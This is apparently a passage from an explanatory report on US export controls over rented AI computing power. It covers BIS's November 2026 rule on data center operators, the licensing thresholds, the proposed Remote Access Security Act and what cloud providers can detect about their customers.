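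BIS will consider national security, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A supplier can investigate its buyer thoroughly and still lose a sale to Malaysia because of concerns about the Malaysian government. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

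The license requirement does not apply if the final recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In that case, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports. Katten writes that the American recipients must report, but Morrison Foerster places the duty on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the items. On Morrison Foerster's reading, a recipient would report only if it passed the items on itself.

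According to National Law Review, a report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users. It must also give the items' control classification, product name and code, TPP, quantity and transaction date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that makes a sale on Friday, January 29, 2027, must report it by Monday, February 1.

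The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement. If the server company sells to an American cloud provider's data center in Malaysia, it needs no license on account of the country, but it must still ask about the data center's customers under Note 3. The monthly reports would not identify those customers, because their listed contents cover only the parties to the hardware sale.

The requirement could have changed the Singapore cases. The original delivery would now need a license, and a resale within the country, like those prosecutors allege Aperia made, would need its own. BIS could therefore have examined the buyer beforehand, instead of leaving that to Dell, Super Micro and Asus. BIS might still have missed a lie, since the inspector the Commerce Department sent in the Super Micro case allegedly saw replicas. People willing to create false end users might also set up an American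 company to receive the servers.

### Objections and BIS's reasons

In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called the AI Diffusion Rule poorly calibrated and objected that BIS would require licenses for mainstream computing products worldwide, regardless of what buyers did with them or how large their clusters were. BIS has since given up worldwide licensing, and § 744.24 depends on the size of the rental and who benefits from it. The five-country requirement depends on neither, so a company selling a few servers to a Brazilian hospital could make much the same complaint about it.

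The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12,000,000 limit in § 744.24 and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Another firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, expects that suppliers and operators may have to demand more information about their customers' customers.

The objection involving the most money may concern past sales. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS now applies its 50 percent test to sales made since 2023, and says that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". A supplier that sold servers in 2024 to a Malaysian data center used mainly by a Chinese company must decide whether to report a sale it had thought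 legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about these past arrangements "contestable", and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule.

BIS defends the new control as "a logical extension" of the old ones. A company headquartered in China could not receive the chips at a foreign subsidiary without a license, so BIS sees no reason why it should be able to rent the same chips from a neighbouring company. BIS also argues that access to this much computing power could help restricted countries develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

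BIS has a strong case for closing the gap, because Chinese companies were openly renting large clusters abroad. Making suppliers do the checking is practical because BIS can reach a supplier that wants American chips far more easily than a data center operator with no American business, and the supplier can withhold the next delivery. But the supplier has to rely on the information the operator chooses to give it. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and suppliers must comply in the meantime.

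## The November 2026 rule: what data centers must know about their users

A supplier can withhold the next delivery of servers, but the data center operator decides who rents the ones already running. The November 2026 rule therefore binds the operator too. The operator needs a license from BIS before it provides restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. To know when it is about to pass that threshold, it may have to ask about people with whom it has no contract.

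### A new use counts as a transfer

BIS regulates the operator through its existing control over in-country transfers, without declaring that renting out computing power is an export. According to WilmerHale, BIS now treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as such a transfer.

The Japanese operator might lawfully buy its 800 H100s in December 2026 and rent them to German and Korean companies. If those contracts end in April 2027 and a Shenzhen company then rents all 800 chips, BIS considers the chips transferred even though the servers have not moved or changed owners, and the operator needed a license before it opened the Shenzhen company's account.

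Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the prohibition applies to whoever possesses the equipment, whether or not they took part in the original sale. It would therefore also cover a company that bought the data hall and its servers from the first operator. WilmerHale adds that BIS made no exception for data centers that American companies run abroad. An American cloud provider can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a license, because the five-country requirement does not apply to it, and still need one to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company.

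Who must apply is less clear when several companies share control. BIS lists "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". If a cloud provider keeps its servers in a building that another firm manages, the manager controls physical access but the provider chooses the customers, so the provider would seem to be making the transfer. A reseller could be the "other party" if, for example, it rented 800 chips for Singaporean customers and later gave them all to a Shenzhen company. The reseller would then have changed the use, perhaps without the operator noticing.

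The operator, like the supplier, breaks the rule only if it has knowledge. It has a good defense if its reseller lied convincingly, but its position is more doubtful if the reseller refuses to answer. BIS presumes that a supplier has knowledge when a data center will not describe its customer checks, though that presumption fits badly when the data center itself makes the transfer. The general guidance on red flags would still apply, and a reseller that occupies most of a hall and will not discuss its customers is an obvious red flag.

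BIS writes in the rule's summary that data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership or control by people in restricted countries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the task as identifying the parties, technologies, end uses and access arrangements, so that a Chinese group cannot escape the controls by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. This requirement comes close to a duty to verify, since the operator must act on what it finds. But BIS mainly describes what the checks should uncover, whereas its 2024 proposal listed the details a cloud provider would have to collect.

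### The February 2027 deadline

Treating a new use as a transfer does not cover rentals that began before the rule. For example, an operator that has rented 800 H100s to a Shenzhen company since 2025 did not start a new use on November 19. BIS covered these cases separately in § 744.24(b)(3). To continue, a data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

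Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. The firm says the rule has no grandfather clause, meaning no exemption for existing arrangements, while Greenberg Traurig calls the same 90 days a "grandfathering period". The first description is closer to the rule's effect, because the operator gets time but no assurance of receiving a license. Comments on the rule close on January 19, which would leave BIS only 29 days to clarify the provision before the deadline.

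BIS did not expressly define "significant volume". Jones Day and Katten both read it as more than 12,000,000 TPP, and WilmerHale says BIS appears to have meant that. This is the natural reading, because BIS uses the same phrase when it summarises the limit on suppliers. However, BIS did not repeat the number. The deadline probably does not apply to an operator that rents 700 H100s (11,082,400 TPP) to a Chinese company, but the operator can't be certain without clarification from BIS.

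The consequences of missing the date are also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licenses would provide relief from. An operator that continues without a license might be violating the regulations, or might only risk the "future export restrictions". Those restrictions might add little, because a supplier that knows about the Chinese customer already needs a license to deliver another server. BIS does have stronger measures, and its summary of the rule mentions Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign persons involved in evasion.

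The largest known leases far exceed any plausible threshold for "significant". Tencent reportedly has a deal to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If they were all H100s, they would total about 1.58 billion TPP, 132 times the limit. Any part of that service running before November 19 would need a license by February 17, and any part starting later would need one before it starts.

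It is unclear whether operators that serve online shops and social media companies can use the exception for commercial recommender systems. Katten found that, according to BIS's preamble, operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license, which conflicts with the exception itself. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

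### The customer's customer

Because the limit covers computing power provided "for" restricted companies as well as to them, the operator must look beyond its own customers. As Holland & Knight reports, BIS explains in the preamble that the word includes service to a permitted customer that is training AI models for a restricted company, participating in the training, or providing models to such a company. (BIS now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI", because of an executive order.)

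The small AI company in Singapore that trains a model for a client in Shenzhen clearly fits the description, even if all its owners are Singaporean. Participation is a vaguer term, and could include a firm in Seoul that uses rented chips to prepare training data for a model its Chinese client will finish elsewhere.

Providing models is potentially much broader. A French company might train a chatbot on 800 rented H100s for the general market and sell access in 40 countries, with one Chinese bank among its customers. Under a literal reading of the rule, its data center is supplying a customer that provides a model to a restricted company. The computing power "for" the bank could be all the chips that trained the model, or only the small fraction of a server that answers the bank's questions. If all the chips count, almost any large AI developer with a single Chinese customer could push its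 data center over the limit. BIS presumably did not intend that, but the explanation in the preamble sets no minimum share. It is also unclear whether a developer "provides" a model to restricted companies by publishing it for anyone to download.

An ownership check would find nothing wrong with the French company or the Singaporean one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says operators may need to know what their customers do for others, but that information is usually only in the customers' own contracts, and it can change without warning. If a developer that has rented 800 chips for its own product takes on a Shenzhen client in March, its account looks the same as in February, and the operator could see little on its machines that would identify the client. BIS would still treat the change in how the chips are used as a transfer.

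### Linked data centers

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Under the definition quoted by Legal 500, data centers are linked when networking connects them so that they "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The law firm Sheppard adds in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* that digital links count as well as physical ones, so two sites can be linked without a private cable between them if software runs them as one pool.

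The definition joins three functions with "and", but Katten paraphrases it with "or". Two sites that only keep backup copies of each other's data would be linked under Katten's version, but not if a link requires all three functions. The difference may matter because many cloud providers keep such copies so that a fire or power cut at one site does not destroy their customers' work.

The quoted definition also does not require the sites to have the same owner. A reseller could rent 400 H100s from one operator in Tokyo and 400 from another in Osaka, join them with its own software, and offer all 800 to a restricted company. Each operator would see 6,332,800 TPP, about half the limit. If the two sites count as linked, both operators are serving a company above the limit, and neither could find this out without asking the reseller what else it rents.

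Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. An operator that kept all its Chinese customers on 750 chips in one building, outside the shared pool, could more easily prove how much they were using, though its limit would stay the same. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises operators to document how they make these calculations.

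### Two customers in one hall

The Japanese operator might expand to 2,000 H100s and rent 500 to the reseller in Singapore, which uses them for one restricted company. A developer in Seoul might rent 300 to train a model for another, unrelated restricted company. The remaining 1,200 would go to customers with no connection to a restricted country.

| Use | Chips | TPP | Share of the center |
|---|---|---|---|
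| Reseller's restricted customer | 500 | 7,916,000 | 25% |
| Model for the developer's restricted client | 300 | 4,749,600 | 15% |
| Other customers | 1,200 | 18,998,400 | 60% |
| Whole center | 2,000 | 31,664,000 | 100% |

Each restricted company is well under 12,000,000 TPP. Together they use 12,665,600 and are over it by 665,600, or about 42 chips.

Lawyers differ on whether to add together the computing power of different customer groups. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive at a data center, which suggests a single total. Katten recommends tracking computing power for each customer group and comparing that with the limit, which suggests separate totals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly resolve the question. The definition of aggregate TPP covers how to add up the chips in a group but not which chips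 belong in it.

There are reasonable arguments for counting customers together and for counting them separately. The limit applies to access "to or for companies", in the plural, and separate totals would let a data center serve only Chinese customers as long as none rented more than 757 H100s. On the other hand, BIS justifies the limit as a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models, and two unrelated companies with 500 and 300 chips cannot train one model together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how the total is calculated among the main points companies should consider commenting on.

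Until BIS answers, a careful operator would add the two amounts together, but that is hard to do. The reseller knows about its restricted customer and the developer knows about its client, while neither knows about the other's. Only the operator can add them, yet its own records show just two permitted customers, from Singapore and Seoul. If the developer signed its client after the reseller signed its restricted customer, the developer's contract put the whole center over the limit, although the developer could not have known.

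### The more-than-half test

A rental under 12,000,000 TPP can still lead to a license requirement, because BIS also applies an older control. Since 2023, § 744.23(a)(3) has required a license to supply advanced chips "for an entity" that is a restricted company. BIS now reads those words to cover chips that such a company bought, directly or indirectly, and chips for a data center where the company uses more than half of the computing power.

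A small operator with 100 H100s has 1,583,200 TPP, about 13 percent of the new limit. If it rents all of them to one Shenzhen company, that company is the exclusive user, and under BIS's interpretation, supplying the chips for its use required a license. If the Shenzhen company instead rented 100 chips in the 2,000-chip center, it would have 5 percent of the computing power, and neither control would apply unless other restricted companies brought the total over the limit.

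For a single restricted customer, the half test is therefore stricter in small centers and the 12,000,000 limit is stricter in large ones. With H100s, the two limits are equal in a center of about 1,516 chips, half of which is 758. The half test is stricter for the hall with 800 chips, where a restricted company could fail it by renting 401.

Even added together, the 500 and 300 chips in the larger example make up 40 percent of the total, so they pass the half test. They may not need to be added, because BIS's explanation refers to "an entity of concern" in the singular. It is less clear what counts as the total. If only 600 of a center's 2,000 chips have customers and a Chinese company rents 400 of those, it has 20 percent of the installed computing power but two-thirds of what is in use. BIS also does not seem to have explained whether a customer fails the test if its share rises above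 half for a week.

### Has the test applied since 2023?

BIS states that § 744.23 "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent to restricted companies as recipients or end users. It therefore advises companies that violated the older control to make a voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation, usually in the hope of a lower penalty.

BIS's argument depends on the word "for". If a Malaysian operator ordered 1,000 chips to fill a contract with a Shenzhen company, it is plausible to say that the supplier shipped them for that company. This reading also lets BIS answer the objection that it had long treated computing services as outside its rules. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier explanation that a cloud provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS could reply that this explanation concerned the rental, whereas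 § 744.23 concerns the earlier shipment of the chips.

The objections are nevertheless strong. Sheppard notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly apply the words "for an entity" to computing power sold as a service, and calls BIS's position retroactive. Legal 500 states that US export controls did not bar such remote access before the new rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the existing rules "arguably did not prevent" it. BIS's own conduct also counts against it. In May 2025 it warned suppliers about cloud providers training models for restricted companies where the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A reader of that guidance would have concluded that ordinary commercial training was allowed, and BIS did not mention a test based on half the center. BIS had also supported the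 Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that BIS thought the existing law insufficient.

BIS's reading seems defensible for chips that a Chinese company effectively ordered through an intermediary. It seems much weaker where an operator bought chips for the general market and a Chinese company later took most of the data hall's capacity. In that case the supplier may not have known at the time of sale that this would happen, and without that knowledge it is hard to argue that the chips were "for" the Chinese company.

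Companies have to decide what to do before anyone settles the dispute. A self-disclosure could reduce a penalty but would concede much of BIS's argument. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. The February deadline makes it harder for operators to stay silent, because an application to continue serving a Chinese customer must presumably describe the existing service. If that customer uses more than half of the center, the operator would have to give BIS evidence of the older violation to get the new license.

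### What operators need from resellers

An operator that wants no restricted users could forbid them by contract, as Katten suggests. The contract would have to cover more than direct rentals, since a reseller could keep a promise not to rent to Chinese companies and still serve the developer in Seoul. Katten therefore also recommends collecting statements about how customers will use the chips, including any model training.

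An operator that does want Chinese customers below the limit would also need the reseller to report how many chips each restricted company uses, directly or through someone else, and to identify the ultimate parent of each large customer. The reseller would have to do this before a new customer starts, because a report at the end of the quarter would arrive after the transfer. To check for linked sites and the kind of pooling described above, the operator would also have to ask whether the reseller combines its chips with capacity elsewhere.

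The operator could manage the total by giving each customer a fixed allowance. In the 2,000-chip center, it could let the reseller use at most 450 chips for restricted companies and the developer at most 300. If both kept their promises, the total could not exceed 11,874,000 TPP, and neither would have to learn anything about the other. The operator would still depend on honest reporting, so it would want an independent auditor to compare the reports with the reseller's customer records.

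Each reseller would have to pass these terms on to its own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to amend data centers' contracts with their customers, as well as those customers' own contracts or terms of service. If the reseller in Singapore sells capacity to a second reseller in Malaysia, the Malaysian company must accept the same reporting duties, or the operator's count will not include the Malaysian company's customers.

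The parties should also agree on who applies for a license and who bears the cost if BIS refuses it. A contract signed in 2025 may commit the operator to provide 800 chips until 2028, with no clause allowing it to stop because of export rules. If no license has arrived by February 17, the operator may have to either violate US rules or break the contract.

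## Whether cloud providers can be required to police use

For 17 years BIS told cloud providers that renting out computing power was not an export and that they did not have to ask a customer's nationality. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS now expects operators abroad to find out who benefits from their chips. Congress has not passed the law that many people thought BIS needed to make this change. Lawyers disagree about whether BIS could act without it, and even if it could, providers can only police the use they are able to detect.

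### What BIS told cloud providers

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the export regulations applied to cloud computing, saying it had "no visibility" into the programs its customers ran. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts a company has described. It concluded that the regulations cover goods, software and technology, and that a provider of computing capacity sends its customers none of these. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

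Providers kept some duties. A provider that sent customers controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the service, was exporting. An American provider also needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. It did not have to look for such work.

Most of the responsibility fell on customers. If an engineer abroad designed a controlled component on rented machines and downloaded the drawings, BIS would not ordinarily treat the provider as the exporter, because the engineer received the benefit. But BIS noted that the engineer could not be the "exporter" either, since its rules reserve that term for someone in the United States. This made it hard to say who had to apply for a license when the customer was foreign. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) nevertheless concluded that BIS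 had put the burden of compliance on users, and warned that the agency's opinions covered only a limited range of situations.

BIS extended this approach twice. In 2011 it decided that a provider did not need licenses for foreign IT employees who could access customers' controlled data. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), it found that no software is exported when customers use a program on a provider's server without downloading it. The lawyer DeButts (2014) thought this completed the explanation of how online software companies could legally serve foreign customers without export licenses.

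In 2016, BIS gave customers a reason to hide their data from cloud providers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a rule from that year under which sending or storing controlled technology in the cloud is not an export if the customer encrypts it end to end and meets certain other conditions. Encryption protects the data from foreign governments and thieves, but it also prevents providers from reading the controlled designs they store.

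### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives first passed a bill to control remote access in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent" access.

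The word "negligent" could matter a lot to providers. Under the existing definition of knowledge, a reseller in Singapore that never asks about its customers, and sees nothing suspicious, may not count as knowing that one of them belongs to a Shenzhen group. Under a negligence standard, the question would be whether a reasonable reseller should have found out. But the bill applies the word to the access itself, which is something the foreign person does. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) interprets the bill's wording as requiring at least a negligent level of awareness that someone is accessing the item remotely. On that reading, the word may mainly exclude people who use a website without any reason to know that it runs on controlled chips.

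The bill would not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases, so negligence could matter only for civil penalties and other administrative measures. It would not require customer checks either. BIS would have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses needed a license.

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in December 2025, is narrower and doesn't mention negligence. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of specifically controlled items, and only when a "foreign person of concern" accesses them from outside the United States. That term covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, people under their jurisdiction, and companies that are located or headquartered in those countries or have an ultimate parent there. The Secretary must find that the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk.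 Examples include training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, and surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The new power would expire after ten years.

Even some supporters seem to have confused the two versions. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Baumgartner of Washington said the bill covered only persons of concern from the four countries, but the text before the House applied to any foreign person.

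The Senate text also covers only infrastructure services, in which the provider rents out machines and the customer installs its own software. It leaves out platform services, in which the provider also manages the tools for building and running programs, and software services, in which the customer uses a finished program. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a company could train the same model on rented machines or on a managed platform. The institute therefore wants the committee to add platforms.

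The House text also appears to cover software services, which would raise a different issue because people use many AI models that way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export or transfer two of its models to foreign nationals. IAPS finds it unclear whether existing law reaches customers who use a model without receiving its weights. The House bill could give BIS authority over such use.

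The table uses particular cases to show how the bills differ from the rule already in force, on the assumption that the Secretary makes the required finding about risk.

| Use of 800 H100s | November 2026 rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen company rents machines in Japan | License required | BIS could require one | BIS could require one |
| Shenzhen company rents machines in Texas | Not covered | BIS could require one | BIS could require one |
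| Shenzhen company trains on a managed platform in Japan | License apparently required | BIS could require one | Not covered |
| Venezuelan company rents machines in Japan | License required | BIS could require one | Not covered |
| Independent Singapore company trains a model in Japan for a Shenzhen client | License required | BIS could require one | Probably not covered |

The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee, and in July 2026 Freshfields still thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. It had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. The bill will lapse if the current Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027, does not pass it.

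### Whether BIS needed the law

Much of the evidence that BIS lacked this power comes from people who wanted to expand its authority. Senator Dave McCormick, the Pennsylvania Republican who leads the Senate bill, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone accessed American chips remotely to train a model. Lawler told the House that the existing controls did not apply to remote access. The Congressional Budget Office states in its cost estimate, *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, that BIS can regulate exports and transfers of technology but "is not authorized" to act when foreigners use it remotely. BIS had backed the bill.

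These statements are not decisive. A bill's sponsors have an interest in describing current law as inadequate, and a budget office estimates costs rather than ruling on an agency's powers. Some supporters were more cautious, including Representative Amo of Rhode Island, who managed the debate for the Democrats and said only that the law did not "explicitly cover" remote access. An agency may also support a bill to replace arguable authority with clear authority.

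BIS's best argument rests on an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises controls on in-country transfers. When the Japanese operator switches its chips from German customers to a Shenzhen company, BIS can argue that it is regulating the chips, as Congress allowed, and not the rental service.

The 2009 opinion gives this argument some support. At the time, suppliers could export certain computers without a license on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, in person or remotely. BIS wrote that this condition still applied when a cloud provider used such a computer, even though the provider's service was outside the regulations. BIS was therefore already distinguishing between a service it did not control and a machine whose remote users it could restrict.

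But BIS then made an exception that helps its critics. In 2009, it decided that the condition did not apply when a provider pooled many machines and could not tell which one a user was on, which excused providers from restrictions they could not practically apply. By contrast, the November 2026 rule counts capacity pooled across linked data centers together, so pooling can put an operator over the limit.

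Critics can also point out that the bill would list remote access separately from in-country transfers, which would be unnecessary if transfers already included it. The Japanese operator can say that its end use never changed, because it was renting out computing power before the Shenzhen company arrived and still is.

WilmerHale writes that the rule seems to assert a broader authority, since it regulates a service that people outside the United States provide. Legal 500 describes the rule as substantially narrowing the old position without overturning it. That seems right for suppliers, whom BIS has long required to consider what a buyer will do with controlled goods. A supplier that knows the Japanese hall is for a Shenzhen company has little reason to object when BIS counts this as an end use. BIS's claim to authority over operators is weaker, especially over those that bought their chips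 before November 2026 for general rental and were never told that taking on a new customer could count as a transfer.

Companies have few ways to settle this in advance. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export control work from the usual provisions for judicial review of agency decisions, so the question may reach a court only when an operator contests a penalty. Most operators that depend on Nvidia will probably comply, because the next delivery of chips matters more to them than winning in court years later.

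### Why data centers in the United States are outside the rule

Relying on exports and transfers leaves out the United States, the country with the most AI computing power. Under National Law Review's interpretation of the text, chips in an American data center involve neither an export nor a transfer, because an in-country transfer can take place only within a foreign country.

A Texas provider needs no license under § 744.24 to rent 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company for training an ordinary commercial model. It must still obey sanctions and the restriction on knowingly helping with certain weapons. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify that customer's identity, but BIS never finalized it.

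It is unclear how much Chinese companies use American data centers. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in January 2025, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He did not say where the chips were, but he mentioned that such capacity was growing fast in Malaysia.

The November 2026 rule gives these customers a reason to move their computing to the United States. An American provider that can no longer serve a Chinese company from Malaysia could offer it the same number of chips in Texas, and the distance would hardly affect a training job lasting weeks. Political pressure may discourage American companies from doing this. There is a security case for preferring Texas, because American investigators can demand records from a provider there and inspect the building. But without customer checks,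 investigators may not know which provider to ask.

Either version of the Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to close the gap, because chips inside the United States are under US jurisdiction wherever the user is. That may now be the bill's main practical effect.

### How the rule reaches operators abroad

US authority over the Japanese operator comes from the operator's chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) says that the controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity", including when a foreign company holds it. The firm warned operators about tenants and subtenants almost a year before the new rule. It wrote mainly for companies that only house other firms' servers, and many of these companies had assumed that export rules did not apply to them.

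The same operator could rent out computing power from Chinese chips made without American technology, and § 744.24 would not apply. By contrast, the older restriction on helping with weapons programs applies to the person, so an American engineer needs a license for such help even if no American equipment is involved.

BIS can take legal action against foreign operators more easily than it can punish them. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS could bring cases against non-US parties that broke restrictions made under the bill, and BIS can already do this under the existing regulations. Fines are hard to collect abroad, so the stronger threat is losing access to Nvidia's chips and repairs. BIS therefore has more influence over operators that are still expanding than over those that already have all the chips they want.

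### What a provider can see

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made an early case for using cloud providers as a point of control. It proposed that the US government have providers check customers who use very large amounts of computing power. It argued that restricting access to rented chips is more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

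*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues, argues that cloud providers could keep records for governments, verify what customers are doing, and in some cases enforce the rules. Its main technical claim is that providers can tell how much computing power a job has used, and whether it is, for example, large-scale training or inference, from non-confidential information they mostly already hold.

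The quantity is easy to calculate. If one account keeps 400 H100s busy for six weeks, the provider can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed on 16-bit numbers and by the 3,628,800 seconds in six weeks:

400 × (989.5 × 10^12) × 3,628,800 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations

Real jobs run well below peak speed, so this figure is an upper limit. It is about 1.4 percent of the 10^26 operations at which President Biden's order would have required a report. The provider can calculate the figure without access to the customer's data.

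A cloud provider has to infer what type of job a customer is running. Training usually keeps many chips working together at a steady, high load, with heavy traffic between servers and regular saving of large files. When a company runs a finished chatbot, the load tends to rise and fall over the day with the number of users, and the servers exchange many small messages with the outside world. A provider can often tell the two apart from power use and traffic volumes. A customer could try to hide the type of job by mixing the two or adding pointless calculations, though the wasted computing power would cost money.

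| What the provider wants to know | What it can use | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Identity papers, company registers, login records | A stand-in with genuine papers |
| Who pays | Bank account, name of the payer, size of any advance | Payment through an affiliate or agent |
| Who owns the customer | Registers, the customer's statements, public filings | Holding companies, or control without shares |
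| How many chips it uses, and for how long | The provider's own meters and invoices | Several accounts working for one company |
| Where users connect from | Network addresses and times | Relays that hide the real location |
| Whether it is training a model | Power use, traffic between servers | Mixed or disguised jobs |
| What the model is for, and for whom | Mostly the customer's word | Almost anything |
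| Who a reseller's users are | Mostly the reseller's word | Almost anything |

Latham & Watkins recommends that cloud companies consider screening network addresses, controlling who can log in, and keeping audit logs. These tools help a provider notice that an account registered in Singapore is always used from Shenzhen, but not that an engineer in Singapore has trained a model and sent the file to Shenzhen from her own laptop.

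How much a provider sees also depends on what it sells. A company that only houses servers sees power use, deliveries and visitors. One that rents out whole machines also knows how many each customer has, but usually cannot look inside them without breaking its own security promises. On a managed platform, the provider runs the training tools, so it may know the type of model, its size and when each job began. The Senate bill covers the rental of machines but not managed platforms, so it applies to the services where providers know less about what customers do.

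Encryption limits what a provider can learn from closer monitoring. The 2016 rule gave customers an incentive to encrypt controlled technology in transit and storage, and Nvidia's H100 and later data center chips can also hide a job's data from the machine's operator while the job runs. Even without encryption, a provider might not be able to tell what a job is for. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket and one that plans them for an army can use the same code and chips, and an outsider reading their data might struggle to tell them apart.

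### The case for and against the providers

Providers object mainly that checks would expose their customers' business, cost money, and lose them sales. The privacy objection is strongest against inspecting what customers run, since a drug company renting chips may have its most valuable secrets on them. It is weaker against asking for the name of a customer's ultimate parent, since many companies already publish it. The Senate bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and industry and report within a year on protecting privacy and reducing compliance costs for companies seeking licenses.

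The Congressional Budget Office expected the House bill to cost private companies more than $206 million, the 2025 threshold at which it must flag such costs. Its estimate combines the cost of compliance with the loss of foreign customers. For large contracts, the lost sales must matter far more. Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia was worth $150 million, and a thorough investigation of its ownership would have cost a tiny fraction of that. A provider with thousands of small customers has a stronger case that the paperwork is a burden. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) adds that companies had built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export.

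Providers also warn that customers will move to rivals that ask fewer questions. This objection was strong against the 2024 proposal but is weaker against the November 2026 rule, which is tied to the chips and binds both American and foreign operators. The rivals most likely to gain are data centers in the United States. A Chinese customer could still turn to a provider using Chinese chips, but these are scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants the Senate to pass the bill, quotes a Tencent cloud executive calling limited chips and computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI.

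Supporters point to the scale of the rentals. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a Barron's report that Tencent had secured 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. If those were B200s, they would total about 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit that BIS later set. The group wrote in February 2026 that this arrangement broke no rule because Tencent did not own the chips, though the deal may have violated BIS's 2023 control as the agency later interpreted it. IAPS calculates that if Chinese companies rented the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as press reports about contracts suggested, China's access to advanced computing power would rise by about 60 percent in 2026. Some of that capacity may not have been running.

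Americans for Responsible Innovation says that China's military quickly adapts commercial AI, and cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of the military's AI contracts. Close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. This doesn't show that any of them used rented American chips, but it suggests that a provider looking only for customers with known military links would miss most military suppliers. That supports a rule based on where a company has its headquarters.

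That rule also stops Chinese companies with no military business. Representative Huizenga of Michigan gave the supporters' answer in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that backs the bill, makes a similar point about controlled chips that remain available through the cloud. The argument is consistent, but it only extends the sales ban to rentals, so anyone who thinks the ban is too broad will think the same of the rental limit. Rentals also have an advantage over sales for the United States, because a provider can switch off a rented chip, while a chip that has gone to Shanghai is hard to recover.

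### Which duties are workable

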